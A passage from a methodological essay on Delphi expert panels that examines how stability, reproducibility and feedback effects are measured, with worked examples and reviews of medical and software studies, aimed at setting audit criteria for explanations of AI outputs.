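Kappa rose for five of the eight statements and fell for three. The paper describes this as a general trend of rising kappas and takes it as a sign of stability, but eight tosses of a fair coin give at least five heads more than a third of the time. The kappas also cover only the ranks, so they don't show how many students gave the same answer twice when asked whether they agreed with a statement.

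An invented panel shows why this matters. Thirty panellists vote twice on whether to accept a criterion for an adequate explanation. In each round 24 of them accept it, but five people have switched in each direction:

| | Accept in round 2 | Reject in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept in round 1** | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| **Reject in round 1** | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | 24 | 6 | 30 |

In both rounds, 80% of the panel accepted the criterion. Twenty of the 30 people gave the same answer twice, so the observed agreement O is 20/30, or 0.667. By chance, 0.8 × 0.8 of the panel would accept twice and 0.2 × 0.2 would reject twice, so the expected agreement E is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.667 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about −0.04, which means individual answers match no better than chance. Of the people who accepted the criterion in round 1, 79% accepted it in round 2, as did 83% of those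 who had rejected it. Only 19 of the 30, or 63%, accepted it both times.

When nearly all answers fall into one category, E is so high that a few changed answers can lower kappa sharply. Lange and colleagues surveyed their patients again within two weeks and found that they repeated 68% of their ratings exactly on the nine-point scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.78. When they collapsed the nine points into three categories, 91% of the ratings matched but kappa fell to 0.58, because 88% of the ratings were now in the top category. Organisers should therefore publish the raw share of repeated answers beside kappa or, better, the whole table of switches.

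McNemar's test is for yes-or-no answers and uses only the people who switched. If b people switch to agreement and c switch away from it, the statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A small panel needs the exact version, which gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if switches in both directions were equally likely. With n = b + c switchers, and k as the smaller of b and c:

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

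C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

In an invented panel of 18, nine panellists accept a criterion in round 1. In round 2, six switch to accepting it and one stops accepting it, so acceptance rises from 50% to 78% (14 of 18). With seven switchers, p is 2 × (1 + 7) / 128, or 0.125. Researchers who treat any p above 0.05 as stable would report this criterion as stable, although 7 of the 18 panellists had changed their minds.

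If five or fewer people switch, the exact test can't reach significance, because even five switches in the same direction give a p of 2/32, or 0.0625. McNemar's test also can't detect switches that cancel out, so for the panel of 30 above, p is 1.

*Entrustment in physician-patient communication* (2021) reports choosing McNemar's test because its panel had fewer than 30 members. The exact calculation is valid for a panel of that size, but the test is designed to detect change and has little chance of doing so with so few people. A p-value above 0.05 is therefore weakest as evidence that answers held steady when the panel is small.

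### What recent studies call stable

Sher, Yasmeen and Bashir (2026), in *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum*, asked dental specialists which concepts students must master. They required at least 80% agreement and a McNemar p above 0.05 between consecutive rounds. Ekkunagul, MacLeod and colleagues (2025), in *Peri‐operative pain management in major lower extremity amputation in vascular Surgery*, called a statement stable if the shares of the panel agreeing and disagreeing each moved by less than 10 percentage points. Tašková, Gittins and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a core competency framework for psychiatric pharmacists*, called an item stable if its median moved by no more than one point and its interquartile range did not grow.

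The table applies these rules to the two invented panels. For the median rule, it assumes a four-point scale on which everyone who accepts the criterion rates it 3 and everyone who rejects it rates it 2.

| Rule or measure | 30 panellists, 80% then 80%, 10 switch | 18 panellists, 50% then 78%, 7 switch |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar p above 0.05 (Sher and colleagues) | Stable (p = 1) | Stable (p = 0.125) |
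| Change under 10 points (Ekkunagul and colleagues) | Stable (0 points) | Not stable (28 points) |
| Median moves by one point or less, range no wider (Tašková and colleagues) | Stable (3 to 3) | Stable (2.5 to 3) |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.04 | 0.22 |

The first panel, in which a third of the members changed their answers, passes all three rules, but the rules give different results for the second. The 10-point rule seems the most useful for a small panel, because it at least detects a large shift in the group. The median rule is very loose on the four-point scale that Tašková and colleagues used, where a median that moves from 2 to 3 changes from "disagree" to "agree".

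Failing a stability rule should also affect whether a statement counts as agreed. Ekkunagul and colleagues listed 32 statements as having strong consensus, but two of them failed the stability rule. One of the two recommends fast-acting opioids as a rescue medication after amputation, and agreement on it had risen by 17 points to 90% in the last round. A third statement entered the survey only in that round, so nobody could check its stability. The paper prints the changes in agreement beside each statement, so a careful reader can discount these three, but someone who only counts the agreed statements would miss the problem.

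Other definitions of stability differ more widely. *Initial validity and reliability testing of the SGBA-5* (2025) required either a chi-squared test showing stable answers between rounds or a change of less than 0.15 in the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Holey and colleagues had objected to chi-squared tests years earlier, arguing that they show whether answers are independent of the round rather than whether the answers themselves are stable. A group's coefficient of variation can likewise stay the same while its members swap ratings. *Delphi Study on the Contextualization of Recommendations for Promoting Healthy Eating* (2024) reports "optimal stability in the panel" because fewer than 15% of the participants had dropped out, which is good retention but doesn't show whether anyone's answers changed.

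### When steady figures mislead

Panellists who drop out are missing from the measures of stability as well as from the percentages. Kappa and McNemar's test can only include panellists who answered twice, so if the dissenters leave, the remaining answers can look very stable. Attrition is often large enough to matter. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 11 to 33% in recent Delphi surveys for research reporting guidelines.

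An organiser can check whether dropouts could have changed a result by assuming that all of them would have opposed the item. Tašková and colleagues began with 32 panellists, ended with 27, and required 80% agreement. An item supported by 22 of the 27 would pass with 81%. If the five who left had all opposed it, its support would be 22 out of 32, or 69%, which is below the threshold. This assumption is harsh, since most people who drop out are probably just busy, but if an item still passes under it, the organiser doesn't need to know why people left.

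Changes in wording are harder to correct for afterwards. In the pharmacists' Delphi, 33 of the 45 items passed in round 1. The round 2 results cover nine others, which Tašková and colleagues had revised because they did not pass. The study therefore has stability figures only for items whose wording had changed, and most items on the final list were rated in only one round. The revisions were meant to preserve each item's intent, and many readers would probably accept that they did.

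Small edits can do more harm when the panel is rating an audit criterion. Suppose 60% of a panel supports "The explanation names a factor whose removal would have changed the action." The facilitator changes "would" to "might", and support rises to 85%, though perhaps nobody has changed their mind. The new criterion is much easier to meet, since almost any input might have changed the action, and a developer could satisfy it without running a test. A steady percentage can be just as misleading if the edit offsets a change in support that would have occurred under the old wording. Freezing the text for the last two rounds and measuring stability only across those rounds avoids both problems.

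Even with a full panel and fixed wording, people may repeat an answer because it is easy. Sher and colleagues found that their panellists "liked to stick to their initial responses" and were reluctant to revisit the same questions. Delphi questionnaires often show panellists their previous answers, and some online forms fill them in, so a tired panellist can appear to have firm convictions. Others shift towards the majority, depending partly on what feedback they see, and then stop changing their answers, which also looks like stability.

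In a study by Lange and colleagues, patients facing surgery received no feedback between two surveys, yet they changed 12% of their ratings on a three-point scale, 25% on a five-point scale and 32% on a nine-point scale. Some patients may have remembered their earlier answers, so the true variation could be higher. Experts may be steadier than these patients, but if a panel rates 30 criteria on a nine-point scale and hardly anyone changes a rating by even a point, the organiser should suspect that panellists copied their earlier answers.

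This kind of variation can leave the group's verdict unchanged. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, studied a Dutch panel of heart specialists who rated 1,126 reasons for performing two heart procedures, in two rounds. Individual members were slightly inconsistent, but the panel as a whole was very consistent. Random changes in individual answers tend to cancel out. The invented panel of 30 might likewise reach 80% agreement in both a third and a fourth round. Its verdict would be repeatable, but the organiser could hardly claim that 24 experts were convinced of the criterion, because most of those in the 80% would have answered almost at random from one round to the next.

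### Putting the same questions to another panel

Repeated answers from one panel can't show whether its members agree for good reasons or because of who they are and what happened in their exchange. A second panel drawn from the same pool of experts is a better test. The best-known trial of this kind used the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a relative of the Delphi that doctors use to decide when a procedure is worth doing. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how panellists read a review of the evidence and privately rate a long list of patient scenarios from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefits outweigh the harms. They then meet, discuss their disagreements and rate the scenarios again. The moderator does not push for consensus. The second round is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused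 by fatigue or misunderstanding.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three separate panels of nine experts for coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three more for hysterectomy. They chose the members at random within each specialty from lists of people nominated by medical societies.

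| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularization is inappropriate | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularization is necessary | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The first row shows how agreement of about 95% can occur with a mediocre kappa. If two panels each judge 6 out of 100 scenarios inappropriate but have only 3 of those in common, they agree on 94 scenarios, mostly because both passed the easy ones. Yet each panel shares only half of the other's objections, and kappa is 0.47.

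Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of operations classified as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, meaning that one panel's criteria rejected about twice as many as another's. The share classified as necessary varied by only 20%. The researchers concluded that such criteria can help compare groups of patients but should not by themselves direct an individual's care. An auditor who must accept or reject a single explanation is in a similar position to a doctor treating an individual patient. If bad explanations are fairly rare, two panels could agree on nearly every specimen and still disagree about many of the bad ones, which the auditor most needs to catch.

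Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert panels*, ran a test closer to the task of defining an adequate explanation. They wanted to define "Continuous Quality Improvement", a term that health services use loosely. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners and researchers to four online panels, two with about 20 members and two with about 40, balancing the two professions. Each panel rated 11 possible features of the definition, saw its own results, discussed them anonymously for a week and rated the features again. A feature counted as important if more than two thirds of the panel rated it above 3 on a five-point scale.

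As intended, disagreement within the panels fell in 36 of the 43 cases that the researchers could compare. The exercise worked less well between panels. After the second rating, all four agreed on only 5 of the 11 features, accepting three and rejecting two. The four-way kappa was 0.36, and the finished definitions had six to eight features.

The panels were more alike before the discussion. In the first ratings, all four accepted four features and all four rejected three, so they matched on seven. After the discussion, agreement had risen within each panel but fallen between panels. This may be partly chance, because the two smaller panels had only about ten people left by the end, and one or two votes could change a panel's verdict on a feature. But the panels would also be expected to diverge if each had partly settled on its own answer.

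One feature received 100%, 100% and 96% support in three of the panels and 62% in the fourth. The fourth panel had not rated that feature in the first phase, which may explain some of the gap. An organiser who had run only one of the other three panels would have had no reason to doubt its near-unanimous result.

Khodyakov and colleagues decided in advance to accept a "fair" kappa, 0.2 or higher, and they consider the online method feasible. That is reasonable for a first trial of a method. But a kappa of 0.36 between panels would be too low for an audit criterion that decides whether a company's explanation passes, because the outcome would depend heavily on which experts the organiser invited.

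Larger panels reduce this problem. Manyara and colleagues took the first-round ratings from three large Delphi surveys, with usable ratings from 175, 333 and 553 participants, and repeatedly drew smaller panels at random. On average, a panel of 20 reproduced the full group's median on 68% of the items, and a panel of 40 did so on 76%. Reaching 80% took 60 to 80 people, and increasing the panel from 80 to 160 people added only about three percentage points. Real panels could differ from one another more than these simulated ones did, because each would also have its own discussion and feedback.

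Most advice on panel size is more lenient. *From Opinions to Outcomes* (2026) suggests 10 to 15 people if their backgrounds are similar and up to 20 if they are not. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (2023) recommends 8 to 23, and notes that in a panel of ten, one person makes up 10% of the result. The upper figure matches the number of health-care quality experts, all with similar training, in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005), which resampled their answers to simulate larger panels. Resampling can show how much the results depend on individual members, but it can't add opinions that none of the 23 held. A panel on explanations of AI outputs would have to mix auditors, interpretability researchers and developers' staff, so the figures from Manyara and colleagues are probably the better guide.

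Fewer than 80 suitable people may be willing to take part. An organiser with 40 could put them all in one panel and get somewhat more repeatable medians, or divide them at random into two panels of 20 and see which criteria both accept. *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care for Youth* (2024), the plan for a Delphi on health care for young people, includes a similar comparison between two panels. For audit criteria, the split seems worth the loss in panel size, because a developer that fails an audit will ask whether other experts would have set the same standard.

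## Randomised trials of what panellists are shown between rounds

A panel's verdict can also depend on what the organiser shows its members between rounds. Medical researchers have tested this by randomly dividing a panel into groups and giving each group different feedback. The groups differ at first only by chance, so if they finish with clearly different lists of agreed items, the feedback caused the difference.

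Most of these trials took place within Delphis run to choose a core outcome set, a minimum list of results that every trial of a given treatment should measure. The task resembles choosing criteria for an adequate explanation. In both, the panel starts with a long list of items that nearly all seem worthwhile, has to pick the essential ones, and can't look up the right answer.

### Ratings from one group or from both

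*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) reports on three Delphis with patients and health professionals. Participants in two of them chose outcomes for trials of colorectal cancer surgery and breast reconstruction, and those in the third chose what surgeons should tell patients before oesophageal cancer surgery. Participants rated each item from 1 to 9, and in round 2 they all saw their own earlier ratings. Half also saw a summary of ratings from their own group only, either patients or professionals, while the other half saw a separate summary for each group.

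The type of feedback had little effect on how often people changed a rating or by how much. In most groups, people changed about half their ratings. The type of feedback did affect agreement between patients and professionals, measured as the share of items that both groups kept or both dropped.

| Delphi | Agreement in round 1 | Round 2, own group's ratings shown | Round 2, both groups' ratings shown |
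|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 67% | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 91% | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 67% | 65% | 78% |

The round 1 figures are not directly comparable with the others. A group kept an item in round 1 if at least 50% of its members rated it 7 or higher, but round 2 required at least 70%. The fall from 91% to 82% therefore doesn't mean that own-group feedback reduced agreement.

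The oesophageal comparison is also limited because people who saw only their own group's ratings received only the items that their group had kept. Agreement could therefore be calculated for 29 items with own-group feedback, against 51 for those who saw both groups' ratings. On the 29 items that everyone rated, the average gap between patients and professionals was 0.40 points with own-group feedback and 0.23 with feedback from both groups. Seeing both groups' ratings probably does bring patients and professionals closer together, but the 13-point difference in the table may not measure that effect well.

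In the other two Delphis, showing both groups' ratings produced agreement on eight more items, seven of which panellists agreed to drop. People who see that the other group doesn't share their priority seem more likely to give it up than to persuade the other group. An audit panel could likewise drop a criterion that only the auditors want.

One colorectal item shows how this might happen. In round 1, "passing blood" averaged 7 among patients and 5 among professionals. In round 2, 79% of the patients who saw only patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings. The number of lymph nodes removed is a counterexample from the same Delphi. Professionals rated it higher than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' ratings were less likely to call it essential (56% against 74%). With just over 40 patients in each arm, chance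 alone could produce a few gaps of this size among 46 items.

Chance also matters for another of the trials' main results, that between 3% and 22% of items, depending on the Delphi and the group, passed under one kind of feedback and failed under the other. Two random halves of a panel would disagree about some items even if they received identical feedback. *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development* (Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues, 2026), a later trial that also divided a panel in two, gives a rough idea of how many. Its halves disagreed about 11% of items in round 1, before anyone had received feedback. Four of the six figures that Brookes and colleagues report are below 11%, and only those for the colorectal patients (22%) and the oesophageal professionals (19%) are well above it.

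Brookes and colleagues also compared the round 2 ratings item by item. Of 240 comparisons, 21 were statistically significant, and about 12 would be expected by chance alone. The trials are fairly good evidence that showing panellists both groups' ratings brings the groups closer together, but much weaker evidence about which items it changes. Brookes and colleagues knew of only one earlier trial that varied whose ratings panellists saw, by Campbell and colleagues, which also found differences in the items that passed.

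In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues (2017) asked participants to rate 79 outcomes for prostate cancer and showed them their own group's ratings, both groups' ratings separately, or a single summary of everyone's ratings. They found no meaningful difference between the three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Agreement between patients and professionals, round 1 | Round 2 |
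|---|---|---|
| Own group only | 91% | 92% |
| Both groups, separately | 90% | 90% |
| Everyone combined | 84% | 87% |

MacLennan and colleagues suggest that patients and professionals already agreed so closely that feedback could change little. That is plausible, but the breast reconstruction panel also began with high agreement, and its results still differed by 12 percentage points between the two kinds of feedback. That difference is only four items out of 34, and the prostate trial had only about 16 professionals in each arm, so neither result is conclusive.

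An audit panel is unlikely to agree closely at first, because auditors and developers have different interests in how strict a criterion is. Showing each group's ratings separately also takes almost no extra work. A combined summary hides disagreement between groups, and *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, warns that the final list will then depend on how many people from each group are on the panel.

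### Lists that grow

A core outcome set is meant to be short. Chalmers and colleagues tried to help a panel shorten one that listed data for an international registry of obesity surgery. Surgeons, dietitians and other professionals rated 97 items. In round 2, they all saw their own ratings beside the medians for their own profession, for the other professions and for everyone. Half of them also saw the five most popular items in each part of the list, which the researchers hoped would make them more selective.

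Both halves became less selective. The number of items that at least 70% of people rated 7 or higher rose from 58 to 70 with the usual feedback, and from 53 to 66 with the top fives. Only 123 of the 272 people who answered round 1 also answered round 2. Dropout can't explain the increases, because the counts for both rounds include only those 123 people.

*"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (Fish, MacLennan and colleagues, 2020) reports growth in three more Delphis, including the prostate cancer study.

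| Delphi | Items in round 1 | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity surgery, usual feedback | 97 | 58 | 70 |
| Obesity surgery, top fives added | 97 | 53 | 66 |
| Anal cancer | 73 | 12 | 14 (one of them new) |
| Stomach cancer | 56 | 11 | 13 |
| Prostate cancer | 79 | 9 | 13 |

Fish and colleagues take this growth as support for running a second round, since the aim is to build consensus. Chalmers and colleagues see it as a problem, because they suspect that panellists tried so hard to agree that they forgot they were supposed to be choosing. The final obesity list has 12 items, so most of the cutting had to happen at a consensus meeting after the survey. Meetings bring back the social pressures that a Delphi is supposed to reduce.

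The medians may have contributed. If 55% of a panel rates an item 7 or higher, its median is at least 7, which the questionnaire defined as critically important. A panellist who gave it a 5 may think the group considers it critical, without realising that 45% rated it below 7. Among the half of panellists who received the usual feedback, support for recording an irregular heartbeat rose from 53% to 80%.

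Showing panellists percentages might have a different effect. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) analysed five Delphis in which 628 mental health professionals judged whether each of 160 to 184 categories was relevant to patients with schizophrenia. Before the last round, the professionals saw what percentage of the panel had judged each category relevant. Support then tended to rise for categories that had at least 75% and fall for the rest. Random variation would tend to move high and low percentages towards the middle, so it is unlikely to explain this pattern.

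The organisers had also told these panellists to keep the list as short as possible, which Barrios and colleagues think may have encouraged them to abandon categories that seemed to be failing. Nobody assigned the percentages at random, so the study can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the feedback. The obesity trial also had no group that answered twice without feedback, so some of its growth might have happened anyway.

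If a panel on explanations follows the medical pattern, further rounds could lengthen its list of criteria. Few experts would object to an explanation that is readable, faithful, complete, explicit about uncertainty and backed by reruns, so panellists who judge each criterion separately can accept them all. An auditor then has to check every criterion for every output, and may check each one superficially. Asking panellists to choose between criteria is probably a better remedy than giving them more feedback. Chalmers and colleagues point to the James Lind Alliance, which sets priorities for medical research by asking people to choose or rank their top ten questions.

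In the obesity trial, the two halves of the panel agreed on 89% of items in round 1 and 96% in round 2, but this increase is not good evidence of reproducibility. In the trial by Khodyakov and colleagues, separate panels became less alike after feedback and discussion. The trials probably differed because both halves of the obesity panel saw medians calculated from the same people, while each of Khodyakov's panels saw only its own results. Groups that receive the same summary tend to move in the same direction, whether or not the summary is a good guide.

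### Separate rounds or continuous updating

Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, randomly assigned 222 parents, health professionals and researchers to either a three-round or a continuous Delphi survey about treatments for newborns with a brain disorder. In the continuous version, people rated an outcome, immediately saw how each group had rated it, and could change their answer at any time before the survey closed.

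In the continuous arm, 83% of panellists completed the survey, while 54% of the other arm finished all three rounds. The continuous panel also produced a longer list of agreed outcomes, with 65 against 50. The two panels classified 25 of the 92 outcomes differently, although neither accepted an outcome that the other rejected. The continuous panel was more favourable in 23 of those 25.

Some of this may be due to drop-out, since the final lists reflect 92 people in one arm and 60 in the other. The continuous format could also affect first ratings. By the time participants reach the tenth outcome, they have seen how others rated the previous nine and may have adjusted their idea of what deserves a high score.

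Participants who joined after the first 17 left 86% of their ratings unchanged, though they were free to revise them. When early recruits did change a rating, they moved about four fifths of the way to the group's final average, and the last recruits moved all the way. The last recruits may have conformed more, but the difference could also arise because the average they saw was already almost final, so moving towards it would bring them closer to the final figure.

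Quirke and colleagues recommend the continuous format because it was faster (14 weeks against 20) and lost fewer people. But without fixed rounds it is difficult to check whether agreement lasts, and for an audit criterion that has to be weighed against the gains in speed and retention.

### Learning or giving way

Convergence is one of the oldest findings about the method. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that the spread of answers in RAND's experiments usually shrank with each round. Panellists might converge because they learn from one another, or because they don't want to be in the minority. An auditor has much more reason to rely on the agreement if it comes from learning.

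Fish and colleagues asked people why they had changed their scores, and could classify 2,068 of the 2,298 written reasons. The most common was having had time to reflect (23%), which needs no feedback. The next was "vicarious thinking" (21%), the researchers' term for trying to see an outcome from someone else's position. About two thirds of these answers mentioned other people's scores.

Professionals cited patients' scores 97 times, while patients cited professionals' scores four times. This is some evidence of learning, since patients know things about living with a disease that surgeons don't. If participants were mainly deferring to authority, patients should have cited professionals' scores more often than professionals cited theirs.

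However, the category also covers people who wrote only that others' scores had influenced them. A surgeon might have inferred from the patients' ratings that a side effect was worse than it looked in the clinic, or might have just copied the ratings. Someone who gave way to the majority might well describe it as reflection. Fish and colleagues caution that people may not know why they changed their scores, or may give the reason they think researchers want to hear.

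Questions with known answers allow a better test because researchers can check whether people move towards the truth. *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) reports one of the best-known experiments of this kind. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) cites it as showing that both statistics and arguments made answers more accurate than no feedback did. Barrios and colleagues cite it as evidence that people follow the majority.

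These findings are compatible. If people's errors are largely independent, the group's median will be closer to the truth than most individual answers, so someone who copies it without understanding anything will usually improve. If the group shares a misconception, copying the median spreads it. Because conformity alone can raise accuracy, a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that an argument persuaded anyone.

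Gürçay and colleagues asked students 16 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building. Some answered twice on their own, and their second answers were no more accurate on any question. Others discussed each question online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10 before answering again, and their answers became significantly more accurate on 12 questions. Their answers also moved closer together on 13 questions when they were paid for their own accuracy, and on 14 when they were paid for the group's. Agreement therefore increased on at least one or two questions where accuracy did not clearly improve.

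These students saw one another's estimates as well as their reasons, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. Gürçay and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues in which people saw only numbers and became no more accurate than people who saw nothing. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Best, in which groups that received reasons and statistics did better than groups that received statistics alone. Both results suggest that the reasons matter for accuracy, although Rowe, Wright and McColl found that statistics alone can help.

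Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, compared two kinds of feedback in a real Delphi. Some experts saw only the panel's reasons, while others also saw summary statistics. Both groups changed their opinions to a similar degree. In one of the questionnaire's two sections, however, the change in agreement differed between the two groups, mainly because agreement fell among the experts who had seen only reasons.

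This is the most direct evidence that seeing the statistics produces much of the consensus, but more experts dropped out of the group that saw them. If those who left were dissenters, their departure would also have raised agreement. Brookes and colleagues cite research showing that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave. In the prostate cancer trial, however, those who left had given much the same average rating as those who stayed.

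According to Barrios and colleagues, an older experiment, reported in Rowe and Wright's *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996), found that people changed their opinions less after reading arguments than after seeing statistics. Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016) found that panellists who changed their minds in a Delphi on farming and forestry policy tended to move towards the majority.

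Panellists may shift only slightly towards the majority in any one round. In the schizophrenia Delphis, when at least 75% of the panel had agreed about a category, panellists moved an average of 5.5% of their ratings to the majority side and 3.7% away from it. The net gain is less than two percentage points, but it would be enough to raise agreement on a criterion from 79% to an 80% threshold.

Panellists seem to conform less to the group when they are reminded of their own earlier ratings. *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (Meijering and Tobi, 2018) reports a randomised trial in which experts without this reminder changed their opinions more often and seemed to move further towards the group. Some may have forgotten their first answer and used the group's as a guide.

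Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from a review of social psychology that pressure to conform survives anonymity and can make a group less accurate when the minority has a valid point. They recommend collecting detailed reasoning from panellists and using it as the feedback. They would not discourage people from changing their minds, since people usually give their own opinions too much weight. Feedback should lead the people who are most wrong to change their answers the most. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found that the size of a group affected how often people changed a forecast but not how much they improved it, so the number of changed answers is a poor measure of improvement.

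On balance, the experiments suggest that panellists learn from one another, but that seeing each other's numbers contributes more to convergence than seeing each other's reasons. This is often harmless or even useful in forecasting. It is riskier on a panel about explanations, because several panellists from one company may share assumptions, in which case their ratings count as several opinions but provide little more evidence than one.

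An organiser could measure the effect by showing panellists the written reasons, asking for a new rating, then showing the numbers and asking again. Any change between these two ratings would be mostly due to the numbers, apart from ordinary variation in people's answers. If the items included explanations whose truth the organiser had already tested, the organiser could also check whether the numbers moved panellists towards the right answer.

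## Panels that rate concrete examples: code snippets and credit decisions

In most of the Delphis described so far, panellists rated general statements or items on a list. In the health-AI panel, 94% agreed that it is important for an explanation to be comprehensible, but two people who voted that way could still disagree about whether a particular explanation is. To find out, an organiser has to show them specimens, which are concrete examples such as one output with its explanation. (The health-AI panel did see two pairs of explanations, but only chose the one it preferred from each.)

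Vague wording can even make agreement easier. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that legislators are more willing to pass an ambiguous law because each can assume it has the meaning they prefer. To measure how much disagreement such wording causes later, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, and had five other AI models judge whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

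Unanimity is a strict test, since five judges who each independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time would be unanimous in only about half of all cases. People might also read some of these rules more consistently than the models did. Still, on the five most disputed rules, He and colleagues usually reduced disagreement by telling the models how to interpret the rule, for instance narrowly or broadly. Such guidance would probably help a human panel too. A panel can write it only if it knows where its members' readings differ, and specimens reveal those differences.

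### Five engineers and eight Java methods

In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first Delphi on how easy code is to understand. Researchers usually study this by giving students code and recording their ratings, answers or reading times, but nobody knew which of these measures matched the judgement of professionals. The Delphi was meant to provide professional judgements to compare them with. About 30 engineers were invited, six qualified and five took part. All five had at least ten years of professional experience.

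The engineers ranked eight Java methods (self-contained pieces of code), each 18 to 22 lines long. In round 1, they wrote down what each method does and how hard it is to understand, then ranked the methods from easiest to hardest, with ties allowed, and gave reasons. In round 2, they saw anonymous summaries of the others' rankings and reasons, arranged around the points of disagreement, and ranked the methods again. In round 3, they discussed the remaining disagreements anonymously in an online forum and ranked the methods a last time.

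Eight methods form 28 pairs, so Arvan and colleagues could count the pairs that all five engineers put in the same order.

| Round | Same order from all five | No conflict, but some ties | Direct conflict | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 17 | 1 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 21 | 3 | 4 | 0.93 |

The last row seems to contain a small error. The paper prints all five final rankings, and recounting them gives five conflicts and two pairs with only ties. The value of W is correct.

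The engineers agreed a good deal before they received any feedback. If they had ranked the methods at random, all five would have agreed on the order of fewer than two pairs.

Arvan and colleagues call the final ranking stable but report no test of its stability. Their rule was to stop when all five rankings matched or after three rounds, and the study ended because it reached the three-round limit. By the recount, conflicts halved between the last two rounds, so the engineers were still changing their minds. Discussion also replaced written feedback at that point, so it is hard to guess what a fourth round would have done.

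Five people is a very small panel. One engineer ranked method 3 as easier than the others did, and was the only one to use ties in the last round. The other four agree on 25 of the 28 pairs, compared with 21 when the engineer is included.

The choice of examples matters at least as much. All five engineers put methods 1 and 2 at the easy end and methods 6 and 8 at or near the hard end. The four methods in between form six pairs, and the engineers agreed on the order of only two. W falls from 0.93 to 0.56 when calculated for those four methods alone. An organiser can therefore get a high W by including a few obviously good and obviously bad examples, although auditors need a panel mainly for the borderline ones.

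Arvan and colleagues used fixed rules to avoid hand-picking code snippets. They found 21 methods that met their criteria in 16 large open-source projects, and kept eight after removing near-duplicates. But the same rules excluded any code that depends on the rest of its project, so the ranking may provide little evidence about the code that engineers find hardest at work. This problem is common in the field. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) notes that most experiments use short methods and small samples, and that their results often conflict even when the methods or datasets are similar.

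### Ranking specimens or scoring them

The engineers ranked the methods instead of scoring them because people use rating scales differently, and one person's 4 may be another's 2. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored AI outputs from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.16. The equivalent figure for the engineers, calculated from W, is about 0.67 in round 1 and 0.92 in round 3. Ranking may explain part of this gap, but the material also differed greatly, and experts' ratings will correlate poorly on any scale if the examples are all of similar quality.

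An auditor has to accept or reject an explanation, but a ranking doesn't show whether even the top one is good enough. Each panellist could set a pass mark by showing where in their ranking explanations stop being acceptable. Panellists would probably disagree about where to put it, but the organiser could at least see whether they disagreed about the order of the explanations or only about the standard for accepting them.

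### Cheaper measures

Arvan and colleagues then gave the same eight methods to 44 computer science students and used Kendall's tau to compare 14 measures of the students' comprehension with the engineers' ranking. When there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs of methods in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The table shows nine of the measures.

| Measure taken from students | Kendall's tau |
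|---|---|
| Time to work out what the code returns for a given input | 0.86 |
| The same, counting correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to write a summary of what the code does | 0.71 |
| Rating of how difficult the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how difficult the code was to understand | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to decide on the task rating | 0.18 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
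| Correctness of the answer about syntax | −0.37 |

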